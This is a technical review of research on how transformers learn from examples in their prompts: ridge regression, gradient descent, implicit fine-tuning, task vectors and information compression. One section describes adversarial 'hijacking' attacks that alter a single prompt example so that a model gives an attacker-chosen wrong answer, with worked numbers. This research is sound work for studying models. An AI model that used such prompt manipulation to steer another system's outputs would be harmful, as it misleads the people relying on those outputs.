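If training pushes models towards ridge regression, a model with enough capacity might learn to implement it. According to Mahankali and colleagues, *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) found that trained transformers do implement ridge regression when they have enough capacity. The paper also describes how a transformer could do the calculation by updating a matrix inverse one example at a time. That description is a claim about what a transformer can represent, and the evidence from trained models is mainly that their predictions match those of ridge regression.

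In the line-fitting problem, least squares gives w = 10/5. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives w = 10/6, which lowers the prediction from 6 to 5. The penalty should match the noise in the outputs, so without noise it should be zero and the two methods give the same answer.

Deqing Fu and colleagues (2023) propose a second-order method in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*. The standard example is Newton's method, the curvature-based algorithm that Ren and colleagues tried in attention layers. It can solve a regression by repeatedly improving an estimate of a matrix inverse. In one dimension, let s be the mean squared input (2.5 in the example) and let a be an estimate of 1/s. The update is

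a_new = a(2 − sa)

and w is a times the average of x × y, which is 5. Starting from a = 0.2, which is the same as taking the first gradient step, the predictions for an input of 3 are:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains. The third Newton prediction matches the fourth gradient prediction, and the fourth matches the eighth. These matches hold in any number of dimensions if both methods start from the same step size. Gradient descent eventually makes every prediction that Newton's method makes, so we cannot tell from a model's final answer which method it uses unless we know how many steps it has taken. With a two-layer model, we might not be able to tell at all.

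### Why agreement on ordinary prompts is weak evidence

Mahankali and colleagues' proof complicates these comparisons, because ridge regression is the best possible predictor on the prompts used in training. Any model that trains well must end up close to it, however it works inside, so agreement with ridge regression on such prompts mostly measures how successful the training was. The same applies to agreement with any other method that gets close to the right answer. With 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions, least squares, a long run of gradient descent and a few more steps of Newton's method all give nearly the same prediction.

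Some unusual prompts also fail to separate the candidates. Zhang and colleagues point out that several behaviours of larger transformers match the predictions of their one-layer theory. For example, if all the variances are equal and the query is perpendicular to every example in the prompt, the theory predicts an answer of zero, and earlier experiments had found this in larger models. But least squares also predicts zero there, if it follows the usual convention of choosing the smallest weights that fit.

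### Misleading prompts as a test

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues looked for such prompts by attacking the models. In a hijacking attack, an attacker changes a few examples to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. If two models use the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should produce the same wrong answer in the other.

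They first proved that an attacker can make the one-layer linear model give any answer by changing a single example in the prompt, and that this holds at every stage of training. The attacker can change either the example's output, if its input is ordinary, or its input, if its output isn't zero.

In the earlier example, with a step size of 0.2, the layer predicts 0.3 × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) for an input of 3. To make it predict 30, the attacker needs the sum in brackets to be 100. The first pair contributes 2, so the second must contribute 98. The attacker can achieve this by replacing (2, 4) with either (2, 49) or (24.5, 4).

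Neither attack works as intended on least squares, which predicts 60 for the first altered prompt and 0.5 for the second. Least squares is also easy to hijack, but it needs a different attack, so the test can tell the two algorithms apart.

Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 2 to 16 layers and up to 12.7 million parameters on noise-free regression, using 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. To attack a transformer, they adjusted chosen examples over 100 gradient steps to bring its prediction closer to a target answer. The targets ranged from close to the correct answer to the answer an unrelated rule would give. They attacked least squares in the same way, with 1,000 steps, and averaged the results for each comparison over 1,000 prompts.

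- **Gradient descent to GPT-2-style models.** Attacks calculated from the formula for the one-layer theory worked almost perfectly on trained one-layer linear models, whatever the target. In GPT-2-style models of every depth they made the predictions worse, but did not move them to the target.
- **Least squares and GPT-2-style models.** The further the target was from the correct answer, the more the two methods' predictions differed. When the attack altered inputs, the gap was considerably larger for attacks designed against transformers than for those designed against least squares.
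- **One GPT-2-style model to another.** These attacks altered the inputs of three examples or the outputs of seven. Between models with 3 or 6 layers that differed only in their random seed, they transferred well. Transfer got worse as the models got larger, even though the models did about equally well on ordinary prompts.

The first result is strong evidence that the larger models don't implement one-step gradient descent. It is weaker evidence on whether they take several steps or use GD++, because the formula describes only one step.

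The result for least squares is harder to interpret. It rules out a model that computes least squares exactly on every prompt, but not one that uses an approximation that breaks down on extreme inputs. Newton's method stopped after two steps is one such approximation. On the original prompt it predicts 4.5, where exact least squares predicts 6. On the prompt altered to include (24.5, 4), it predicts about −1,700, where exact least squares predicts 0.5. An attack on such a model would exploit the breakdown and so fail against exact least squares. This would also explain why attacks on transformers transferred less well than attacks on least squares.

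Something similar might explain the differences between seeds. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models with the same architecture and training may learn different algorithms, but acknowledge that they might instead implement one algorithm in different ways. Their 16-layer models also behaved anomalously throughout, and the 12-layer and 2-layer models sometimes did, so the trend with size may partly reflect irregular training. Examining the models' internal calculations, which the attacks do not do, would help to settle this.

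Either way, it seems too general to talk about "the algorithm that transformers learn", because models with the same architecture can learn different ones. Anwar and colleagues also trained models on altered prompts, which made them much harder to hijack. Some models trained against attacks on three examples could resist attacks on seven. Neither a gradient step nor least squares can ignore a suspicious example, so these models must have learned something else.

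### From example pairs to sequences

The original construction requires each token to contain both an input and its output, which is not how text is formatted. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), by von Oswald and another group of colleagues, extends the account to models that predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item is a linear function of the previous one, plus noise, and the function is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences.

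In the proposed mechanism, early attention copies each item into the next token to create the missing pairs, and later layers fit a linear rule to these pairs. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the copying stage produces the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the current item, 4, is the query. One gradient step of size 0.2 gives w = 1 and predicts 4. A second step gives w = 1.5 and predicts 6, closer to the correct answer of 8.

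The paper calls this mesa-optimisation, meaning that one optimisation process, training, has produced a model that runs another internally. The inner objective is how well a rule predicts the sequence so far. This version is more relevant to language models than regression on ready-made pairs, because the model learns to fit a rule just by predicting the next item. But the sequences are designed to follow linear rules, and separate tests are needed to find out whether models trained on natural text do anything similar.

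### Prompts with a different distribution of inputs

A one-layer linear model learns its preconditioner from the training prompts and stores it in its weights, so it cannot recalculate the preconditioner for a new prompt. Zhang and colleagues show that the model therefore copes with some changes but not others. It can handle noisy outputs and unfamiliar queries if the prompt is long enough. But if the inputs of the examples are twice as large as in training, its predictions are four times too large, as in the line-fitting problem, where the answer was 24 instead of 6.

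Training on prompts with many different input distributions doesn't solve this problem for the linear model, because it still uses the same preconditioner for all of them. Larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, especially when trained on varied distributions. This is further evidence that they do something more adaptive than a gradient step with a fixed preconditioner.

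Most of this work also assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent of one another, which is rarely true of real sequences. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens to linear attention when nearby examples have similar inputs. If the query is independent of the examples, a correlated prompt is worth the same as a shorter independent one. Its effective length is

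ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

where ℓ is the number of examples, ρ is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and k₂ measures the overall correlation and equals 1 when there is none. Suppose there is no noise, neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation fades exponentially with distance. Then k₂ is about 2.1, and 40 examples are worth about 19 independent ones. The formula comes from a theory for inputs with many dimensions, and it can fail if the correlations extend over much of the prompt. Experiments with softmax attention also followed it approximately.

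When the query was also correlated with the examples, errors fell in all the models, but much more with softmax attention than with linear attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that the softmax lets a model give more weight to the examples most relevant to the query. A step of plain gradient descent can't do this, because it gives every example the same weight in the loss, whatever the query is. For a query of 2.1, a model with softmax attention can rely mainly on a nearby example such as (2, 4), which is closer to looking up similar cases than to fitting a line. The linear theory doesn't capture this advantage, which should matter most for data like text, where the current word usually depends on recent ones.

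## Do pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

Researchers trained the regression models only on solved examples, which directly rewarded fitting a rule to the prompt. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token of natural text, with no special training for in-context learning. Yet it often classifies reviews or news stories more accurately when the prompt includes a few labelled examples. One explanation is that the examples act as a short round of extra training during the forward pass. Tests on pretrained models give this idea little support, but they don't rule out a weaker version in which some layers fit a small implicit model.

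### The implicit fine-tuning claim

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples for one task. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that in-context learning is an implicit form of it. They start with a linear layer whose weight matrix is W₀. Training this layer by gradient descent on inputs xᵢ adds an update ΔW to W₀. For a new input x, the trained layer's output is

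(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

where eᵢ is the error signal for input i, already multiplied by the step size. The sum on the right is linear attention, with x as the query, the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. The line-fitting example had the same form, and its errors were simply the example outputs because w started at 0.

Dai and colleagues then read the equation from right to left. They drop the softmax and split the attention output into a part that comes from the query's own text and a part that comes from the examples:

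Attention(q) ≈ (W₀ + ΔW)q

Here W₀ is the sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ over the tokens of the query text, and ΔW is the same sum over the tokens of the examples. Adding examples to the prompt therefore has the same form as updating a weight matrix. Dai and colleagues call the examples' values "meta-gradients".

Every linear attention head can be written as a weight update of this form, even one with random weights, so the equation alone doesn't show that a head performs gradient descent. In gradient descent the values are errors, so the update lowers a loss, but an attention head's values can be anything. If a head gives the values 7 and −5 to examples with keys 1 and 2, the "update" is 7 × 1 + (−5) × 2 = −3, which has the same form as the update that fits the line. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore rests on experiments.

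Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. They ran each model without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. To make the comparison closer, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. They then measured similarity in four ways:

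- **Predictions.** In-context learning gave the right answer for 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the texts that fine-tuning had corrected.
- **Attention outputs.** They measured the cosine similarity between the change that the examples made to each attention layer's output and the change that fine-tuning made. A value of 1 means the same direction. The averages were 0.186 and 0.225, compared with about zero for random changes.
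- **Attention to the query's text.** The scores under in-context learning had a similarity of 0.44 and 0.43 with those of the fine-tuned model, and 0.34 and 0.36 with those of the original model.
- **Attention to the examples.** Kendall's tau between the two methods' rankings of the example tokens was 0.19 and 0.21, compared with zero for random weights.

The predictions overlap so much partly because in-context learning was so accurate. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. A method that classifies 92.7% of sentences correctly will also get right most of the sentences that another method corrects, however it works. The large gap in accuracy is also hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the two methods as equivalent.

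The other three scores are positive but low, and random changes are a weak baseline. Examples and fine-tuning both make the model better at the task, so the changes they produce are probably more similar to each other than to random changes.

Dai and colleagues also added momentum to attention by adding a sum of earlier value vectors that gives older ones less weight. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six tasks with examples in the prompt from 51.9% to 54.7%. They present the gains as further support for their theory. But they point out that the extra term favours recent tokens, a preference that earlier work had already found to help language models.

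### Similarity in untrained models

Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output to length 1 before measuring how far it had moved. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rescaling makes unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two random changes, each of length √3, are perpendicular to z and to each other. Both new outputs have length 2, so rescaling halves them. Each now contains only half of z, so both seem to have moved away from z, and the similarity between the two movements is 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removing the rescaling lowered the average similarity from 0.187 to 0.102.

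They also revised the measure of attention to the query's text to compare changes in the attention scores instead of the scores themselves. A model that changes little during fine-tuning still resembles the original, whatever the direction of the change, and this resemblance can dominate the older measure.

The comparison with a randomly weighted model, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt, was more damaging. The table gives the corrected scores.

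| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention, trained | Attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the similarity averages about 0.09 in both the trained and untrained models, so pretraining does not increase it. The result for attention scores is less clear. Their similarity averages 0.22 in the trained model and 0.15 in the untrained one, but most of the difference comes from SST5. The comparison also leaves out AGNews, a set of news stories on which the trained model had its highest attention-score similarity, 0.50. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models match or beat trained ones, which is true of the outputs but too strong for the attention scores.

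### Information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to expect a mismatch. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using gradients that depend on all the layers after it. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a in the first layer and by b in the second. The gradient for a is the error times b times x, so it depends on the second layer. In a forward pass, the first layer finishes before the second begins, so it has neither b nor the final error. Pretraining could perhaps build some knowledge of b into the first layer, because b no longer changes afterwards, but the first layer would still lack the error on a new example.

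They therefore designed a variant of fine-tuning that a forward pass could more plausibly imitate. It uses the model's final step to convert each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, then adjusts only that layer to improve the prediction, so no gradient passes between layers.

This variant resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for the outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for the changes in attention. Both scores rose on every dataset except AGNews, where both fell. The variant scored much higher than the untrained models on attention, but only slightly higher on outputs, and not in every case.

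In layers 12 to 17, ordinary fine-tuning matched the changes in attention more closely than the variant did. The layer-by-layer gradients were also larger, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this caused some of the improvement. Even the better scores are far from 1, so the result is stronger evidence against ordinary fine-tuning as a model of in-context learning than it is for the variant.

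Deutch and colleagues' criticism does not apply to the regression theories. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, whereas the regression work concerns gradient descent on a small implicit model such as a line. The gradient for a line depends only on the examples and the current prediction, so computing it requires no information from later layers. Deutch and colleagues accept that this weaker kind of correspondence might hold. They also note that their scores rely on every layer taking part, so the scores could miss an algorithm that runs in only a few.

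### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The universal one is that in-context learning in any pretrained transformer, on any well-defined task, is equivalent to gradient descent on all or part of the model. The other is only that, for a given task, some transformer exists for which this equivalence holds. They tested the universal hypothesis mainly on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters.

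One test compared LLaMA's weights with those in the linear-attention construction from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. If the construction were scaled to LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in its value matrix. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

This rules out the weights exactly as written, but a layer can do the same calculation without any zeros. For single-number inputs, the construction has Q = K = [1, 0; 0, 0]. If we rotate the axes used to describe the tokens by 45 degrees, both matrices become [½, ½; ½, ½] and every attention score stays the same. There is little reason to expect training to favour one set of axes over another. The rank of the matrices, meaning the number of independent directions in each, would be a better test because it doesn't change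 with the axes.

Shen and colleagues also object that the construction divides the step size by the number of examples, so fixed weights give the intended step for only one length of prompt. Language models handle prompts with one example or many, and the construction does not explain how they would adjust, whichever axes are used.

Shen and colleagues also compared the model's outputs under in-context learning and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one, two, four or eight examples from each of four datasets, for up to 200 passes. Some runs updated all the weights, while others updated only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where they guessed an implicit model might be. For each method, they listed the ten most likely next tokens. The lists from in-context learning and fine-tuning had fewer tokens in common than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different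 orders.

Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on AGNews. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. They suggest that the prompt helps the model recognise a task it already knows, whereas fine-tuning on only a few examples overfits.

These differences are good evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, but weaker evidence against the idea that the network updates an implicit model. In the regression construction, the value matrix holds only the starting value of the implicit weight w. The network never stores the updated w, only its effect on each token. Updating a real value matrix for many passes could therefore give very different answers from taking a few gradient steps on w.

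The universal hypothesis is also easy to refute, because one model failing on one task is enough. Few of the researchers whom Shen and colleagues criticise claim so much. Dai and colleagues studied GPT models on classification, and von Oswald limited the claim of mechanistic understanding to attention-only models and simple problems. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their universal version may be too strong, and that a more reasonable one might apply only to certain tasks or numbers of examples. Their results leave such restricted versions largely untested.

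### Does the order of examples rule out gradient descent?

Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models often give different answers when the same examples appear in a different order. Shen and colleagues argue that the models therefore can't be learning from prompts by standard gradient descent.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can process examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. The restriction on attention in a text-generating model leads to something similar. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed the regression construction when each example can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Every example then has its own implicit weight, which the next layer updates by

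wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵢxᵢ)xᵢ

where the sum runs over examples 1 to j. The query uses the weight of the last example.

Suppose the prompt contains two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4), and η is 0.2. After one layer, the last example's weight is 0.6 in either order. After two layers, it is 1.12 if (1, 4) comes last and 1.10 if (1, 2) does. With more layers, it approaches 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the last example determines the answer. If the examples could all attend to one another, the weight would approach 3, the least-squares answer, in either order.

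Ding and colleagues prove that the restricted layers approach the result of online gradient descent, which takes the examples one by one. That result may differ from the least-squares solution no matter how many examples there are. In their experiments, models in which all the examples could attend to one another consistently did better, including large language models such as T5 and PaLM 2.

So sensitivity to order rules out gradient descent on the whole set of examples at once, but not every gradient-based algorithm. Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this reply. On AGNews, they put eight examples in ten orders and compared in-context learning with two order-dependent methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either method.

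But they ran these methods for up to 200 passes over the examples, measuring every 20 passes, and the effect of order faded as training went on. A forward pass reads the prompt only once, so a single pass of stochastic gradient descent would be a fairer comparison. Order sensitivity is not evidence for online gradient descent either, since any method that gives recent tokens more weight would also show it.

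### Context as a change to the MLP's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of a prompt without dropping the softmax. Let a be the attention layer's output for a query when the prompt has no examples, and a_C its output when the prompt has them. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a matrix W. Dherin and colleagues define

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

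Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), so (W + ΔW)a equals Wa_C. The MLP with altered weights therefore gives exactly the same output without examples in the prompt as the original MLP gives with them.

For instance, let a be (1, 0), a_C be (1, 2) and W be [1, 1; 0, 1]. Then ΔW is [2, 0; 2, 0], and W + ΔW is [3, 1; 2, 1]. Multiplying W + ΔW by (1, 0) gives (3, 2), the same result as multiplying W by (1, 2). ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change to W that makes the two results equal. With a residual connection, the MLP's final bias vector also has to change.

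The model never performs this update. Dherin and colleagues call it implicit because it belongs to a different calculation that gives the same result. The update also depends on the query, since a query with a different *a* generally needs a different ΔW, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all queries.

Dherin and colleagues show that adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes with the form of online gradient descent. But they remark that any additive sequence of updates can take this form. For example, if a weight w goes from 1 to 4 and then to −2, these are gradient steps with a learning rate of 1 on the losses −3w and then 6w. We can write down these losses only after seeing the moves, so they don't explain why the weight moved or predict where it will go next.

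The identity also holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network that gains nothing from examples, so it cannot explain why pretraining makes in-context learning possible. Dherin and colleagues argue that the interesting part is the content of each update, which measures how much a new token changes the attention output. They show that for linear attention with suitable weights, the updates add up to a gradient step on a least-squares loss. Like the earlier existence results, this shows that such weights are possible, but not that pretrained models have them.

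They also compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning. They gave a transformer a growing set of examples and calculated the implicit change to its MLP. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP on the same examples by stochastic gradient descent. The two procedures lowered the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This result is more informative than the identity because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. However, the transformer had been trained on linear regression, so the result is not direct evidence about language. An untrained network would be a useful baseline here too.

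In a further regression experiment, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single weight change to up to 100 queries at once. The change approximated the model's behaviour on new queries better as they fitted it to more queries. A change that works for many queries is closer to what people usually mean by learning a task than one recalculated for every token.

### Evidence from newer models

Two papers from late 2025 extend the identity to models closer to those used in practice. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) prove a version that holds for any token and any layer, and that includes layer normalisation in its usual place. They test it on a five-layer transformer trained on regression and suggest analysing language models next.

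Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, tested language models, including versions of Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With altered weights and no prompt, the model produced the same text as the original model did with the prompt, and almost the same probabilities.

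But Goldwaser and colleagues found the altered weights by first running the original model with the prompt and recording each layer's output. They then calculated weight changes that would reproduce those outputs, and repeated this for every new token. So they needed the model's answer before they could describe how the prompt led to it. They also note that infinitely many weight changes would work, and that in theory changing the last layer alone would be enough. The match is strong evidence that the mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show which layers learn from the prompt or what algorithm they use.

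*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) applies the optimisation view to prompts that contain a model's earlier, scored attempts at a task. It proves that attention with certain weights can combine the attempts in a way that resembles REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives more weight to actions with higher rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Like the regression construction, the proof shows only that attention could work this way.

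The direct comparisons with fine-tuning are now mostly of historical interest, because their main models date from 2023 or earlier and had at most 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues found that the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning changed little between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but we can't infer much about today's far more capable models from such a narrow range. Repeating the corrected measurements on a newer open model, with an untrained baseline, would probably take little compute, since Deutch and colleagues' whole project took the equivalent of 12 hours on one graphics processor.

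### Mechanisms found by intervention

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism by changing activity inside models, without assuming that it is an optimisation algorithm. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Quill" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "Quill" and makes the model more likely to predict it again. To do this, it relies on an earlier head that copies information about each token into the next one. The account of gradient descent on sequences uses the same kind of copying step, so finding one in a model doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

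Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads drive much of in-context learning. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for larger ones.

A looser form of the same matching could copy the labels of the examples most similar to a query. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives the right answer, 4, for a query of 2. For a query of 10, it would probably still copy the 4, whereas fitting a line gives 20. Queries far from the examples can therefore distinguish copying from regression.

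In 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues, and separately Eric Todd and colleagues, suggested that the model compresses the examples into a vector that steers it towards the task, called a task vector or function vector. Both groups took such vectors from runs with examples and inserted them into runs without any, and the model often still performed the task.

A task vector need not contain all the information required for the answer. Suppose a prompt lists "gold: Au" and "iron: Fe" and then asks for tin. The answer, Sn, isn't in the examples, so the model must have learned it in pretraining. The examples only have to indicate that the task is to give chemical symbols. The model doesn't seem to be fitting a new rule from scratch here, though a gradient step could also produce the answer by making existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

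Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small set of directions in the model's activity that carries the task. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all followed one factual relation, and corrupted versions with inconsistent examples. They then copied part of the model's activity from a clean run into a corrupted one. Copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Copying all the other dimensions instead restored none of it.

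Inserting activity from a different relation redirected the model's answers towards that relation, while using random sets of directions of the same size had little effect. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and for a task involving rules across languages. This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the intervention changed the answers in the way the theory predicted. Tang and colleagues caution that copying activity can steer a model through directions it doesn't normally use. They limit their conclusion to groups of tasks with a shared structure, and do not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

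These findings challenge implicit fine-tuning more than they challenge the idea of an implicit model. An intervention can show which activity carries the task without showing how the model calculated it from the examples. Tang and colleagues' theory treats that calculation as ridge regression over a few task directions, which some form of gradient descent could approximate.

Tracking the task vector as examples are added to the prompt might help distinguish online gradient descent from averaging. In online gradient descent, each update is proportional to the current error, so an example that the model already predicts correctly should barely move the vector. If the model averaged information from the examples, a correctly predicted example could move the vector as much as a surprising one.

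## Do trained language models compress their representations?

"Compression" has at least three meanings in this research, and a model can compress in one sense without doing so in the others. The finding that so few of Llama-3-8B's dimensions carried the task in a prompt therefore doesn't show that language models compress in every sense.

### Short codes, lost information and fewer dimensions

A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in few bits. A suitable code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability ½ takes 1 bit and one with probability ⅛ takes 3. The training loss of a language model is the average of this length over tokens, usually measured in nats instead of bits. Every good language model therefore compresses text in this sense, whether or not its layers compress their representations.

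Compression can also mean losing information, which happens when different prompts lead to the same vectors, or to vectors too similar to tell apart. Finally, it can mean that the token vectors within one prompt occupy only a few dimensions. CRATE's coding rate measures this, and it usually fell from layer to layer in trained networks.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example that helps to separate the three. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin gives A 80% of the time and the other 20%, and both give B otherwise. After AAB, the probability that the next toss gives A is 0.68. It is the same after ABA or BAA, because it depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs. A model that kept just this difference would predict as well as possible, even though it had lost the order of the letters.

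Another model could encode the whole sequence as a single number, such as 0.112 for AAB and 0.121 for ABA, using one dimension without losing information. A broken model that produced the same three perpendicular vectors for every three-letter sequence would use three dimensions but retain no information about which sequence it received.

### Can the prompt be recovered?

In a strict sense, language models lose almost no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a text-generating transformer almost surely gives different final vectors for different prompts. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives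 the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights almost never fall in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from one layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the vector there.

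The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that coarse rounding can give different prompts the same representation. Information can also be present but hard to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that each set of vectors has a single correct source text, and that the difficulty is in computing it. A later layer may not use a difference in the sixth decimal place. So whether a model "discards" information depends on the precision we choose, as does the length of a lossy code.

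### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, an idea from Naftali Tishby and colleagues, describes an ideal way to discard information. The representation Z should retain little about the input X except what helps to predict the output Y. Formally, it should minimise

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The constant β sets the value of predictive information relative to the cost of storing it.

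Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that training brings language models close to this ideal. They take X to be the preceding text and Y the text that follows. Because the model computes Z from X, Z cannot contain more information about Y than about X. They treat a model as optimally compressed when the two amounts are equal, and measure closeness to this bound by the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z).

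They estimate the information as follows:

1. They scale each token vector to length 1 and compare it with 100 random directions. A softmax turns the similarities into a share for each direction.
2. They average these shares over the tokens in 10,000 samples of web text and compute the entropy, which is high if the shares are even.
3. They repeat the calculation for tokens with the same label, such as the same current word, and subtract the average entropy within labels from the overall entropy.

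Suppose the vectors could point in only two directions, and "cat" always had one direction and the equally common "dog" the other. The entropy of the directions would be 1 bit overall and zero within each word, so the vectors would contain 1 bit of information about the word. Conklin and colleagues average their estimates over all the layers.

They applied this to checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo2, a family of open models. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the following text increased at first. Then, as the loss levelled off, information about the input fell and the ratio moved towards 1. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted away from the bound instead, which they attribute to its size. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. They attribute this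 to Pythia's much smaller training set. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could make the theory fit almost any pattern of results across model sizes.

Across 47 open models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The correlation was −0.38 for information about the current token and 0.08 for information about the next one. The ratio didn't predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). Information about which of two answers human raters preferred predicted average performance better than the ratio did (0.76).

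A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The models also come from six families with shared data and training methods, so they are not 47 independent cases. Nobody altered the ratio to see whether performance would change.

### How much depends on the estimator?

The benchmark correlations use only the current token as the label for X, so a model that adds context to its vectors could appear to be forgetting its input. For example, a model might start with similar vectors for every use of "bank", then learn to separate river banks from savings banks. The vectors for "bank" would become more varied, which raises the entropy within that label and can lower the measured information about the input, even though the vectors now contain more information about the prompt. Conklin and colleagues' results fit this reading, since in better models a smaller share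 of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about its recent context.

They also used labels of two, three and four tokens, and OLMo2 7B went through the same two phases. But with three or four tokens, information about the following text also fell. The ratio can rise despite such a loss. For example, if I(X; Z) drops from 0.14 to 0.09 and I(Y; Z), the information about the following text, drops from 0.10 to 0.08, the ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

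The bound is also an approximation. The best achievable trade-off may lie below the straight line on which the two amounts are equal, but it is intractable to compute for natural language. With four-token labels, some models appear to cross the line, which should be impossible. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of most four-token sequences.

The two phases seem fairly robust. They still appeared when Conklin and colleagues halved the number of random directions or used other datasets. Earlier researchers had disputed how general the phases were in small networks, where the compression phase could depend on the type of nonlinearity and some networks generalised without compressing.

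Even if the result is right, it concerns the whole model over training and does not show that each layer compresses its input. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured entropy across many texts at fixed positions in Llama 3.2-1B and found more information in deeper layers. As Chedid explains, a layer cannot add information about the next token to the full set of vectors, because it computes its output from them, but attention can gather information from several positions into one.

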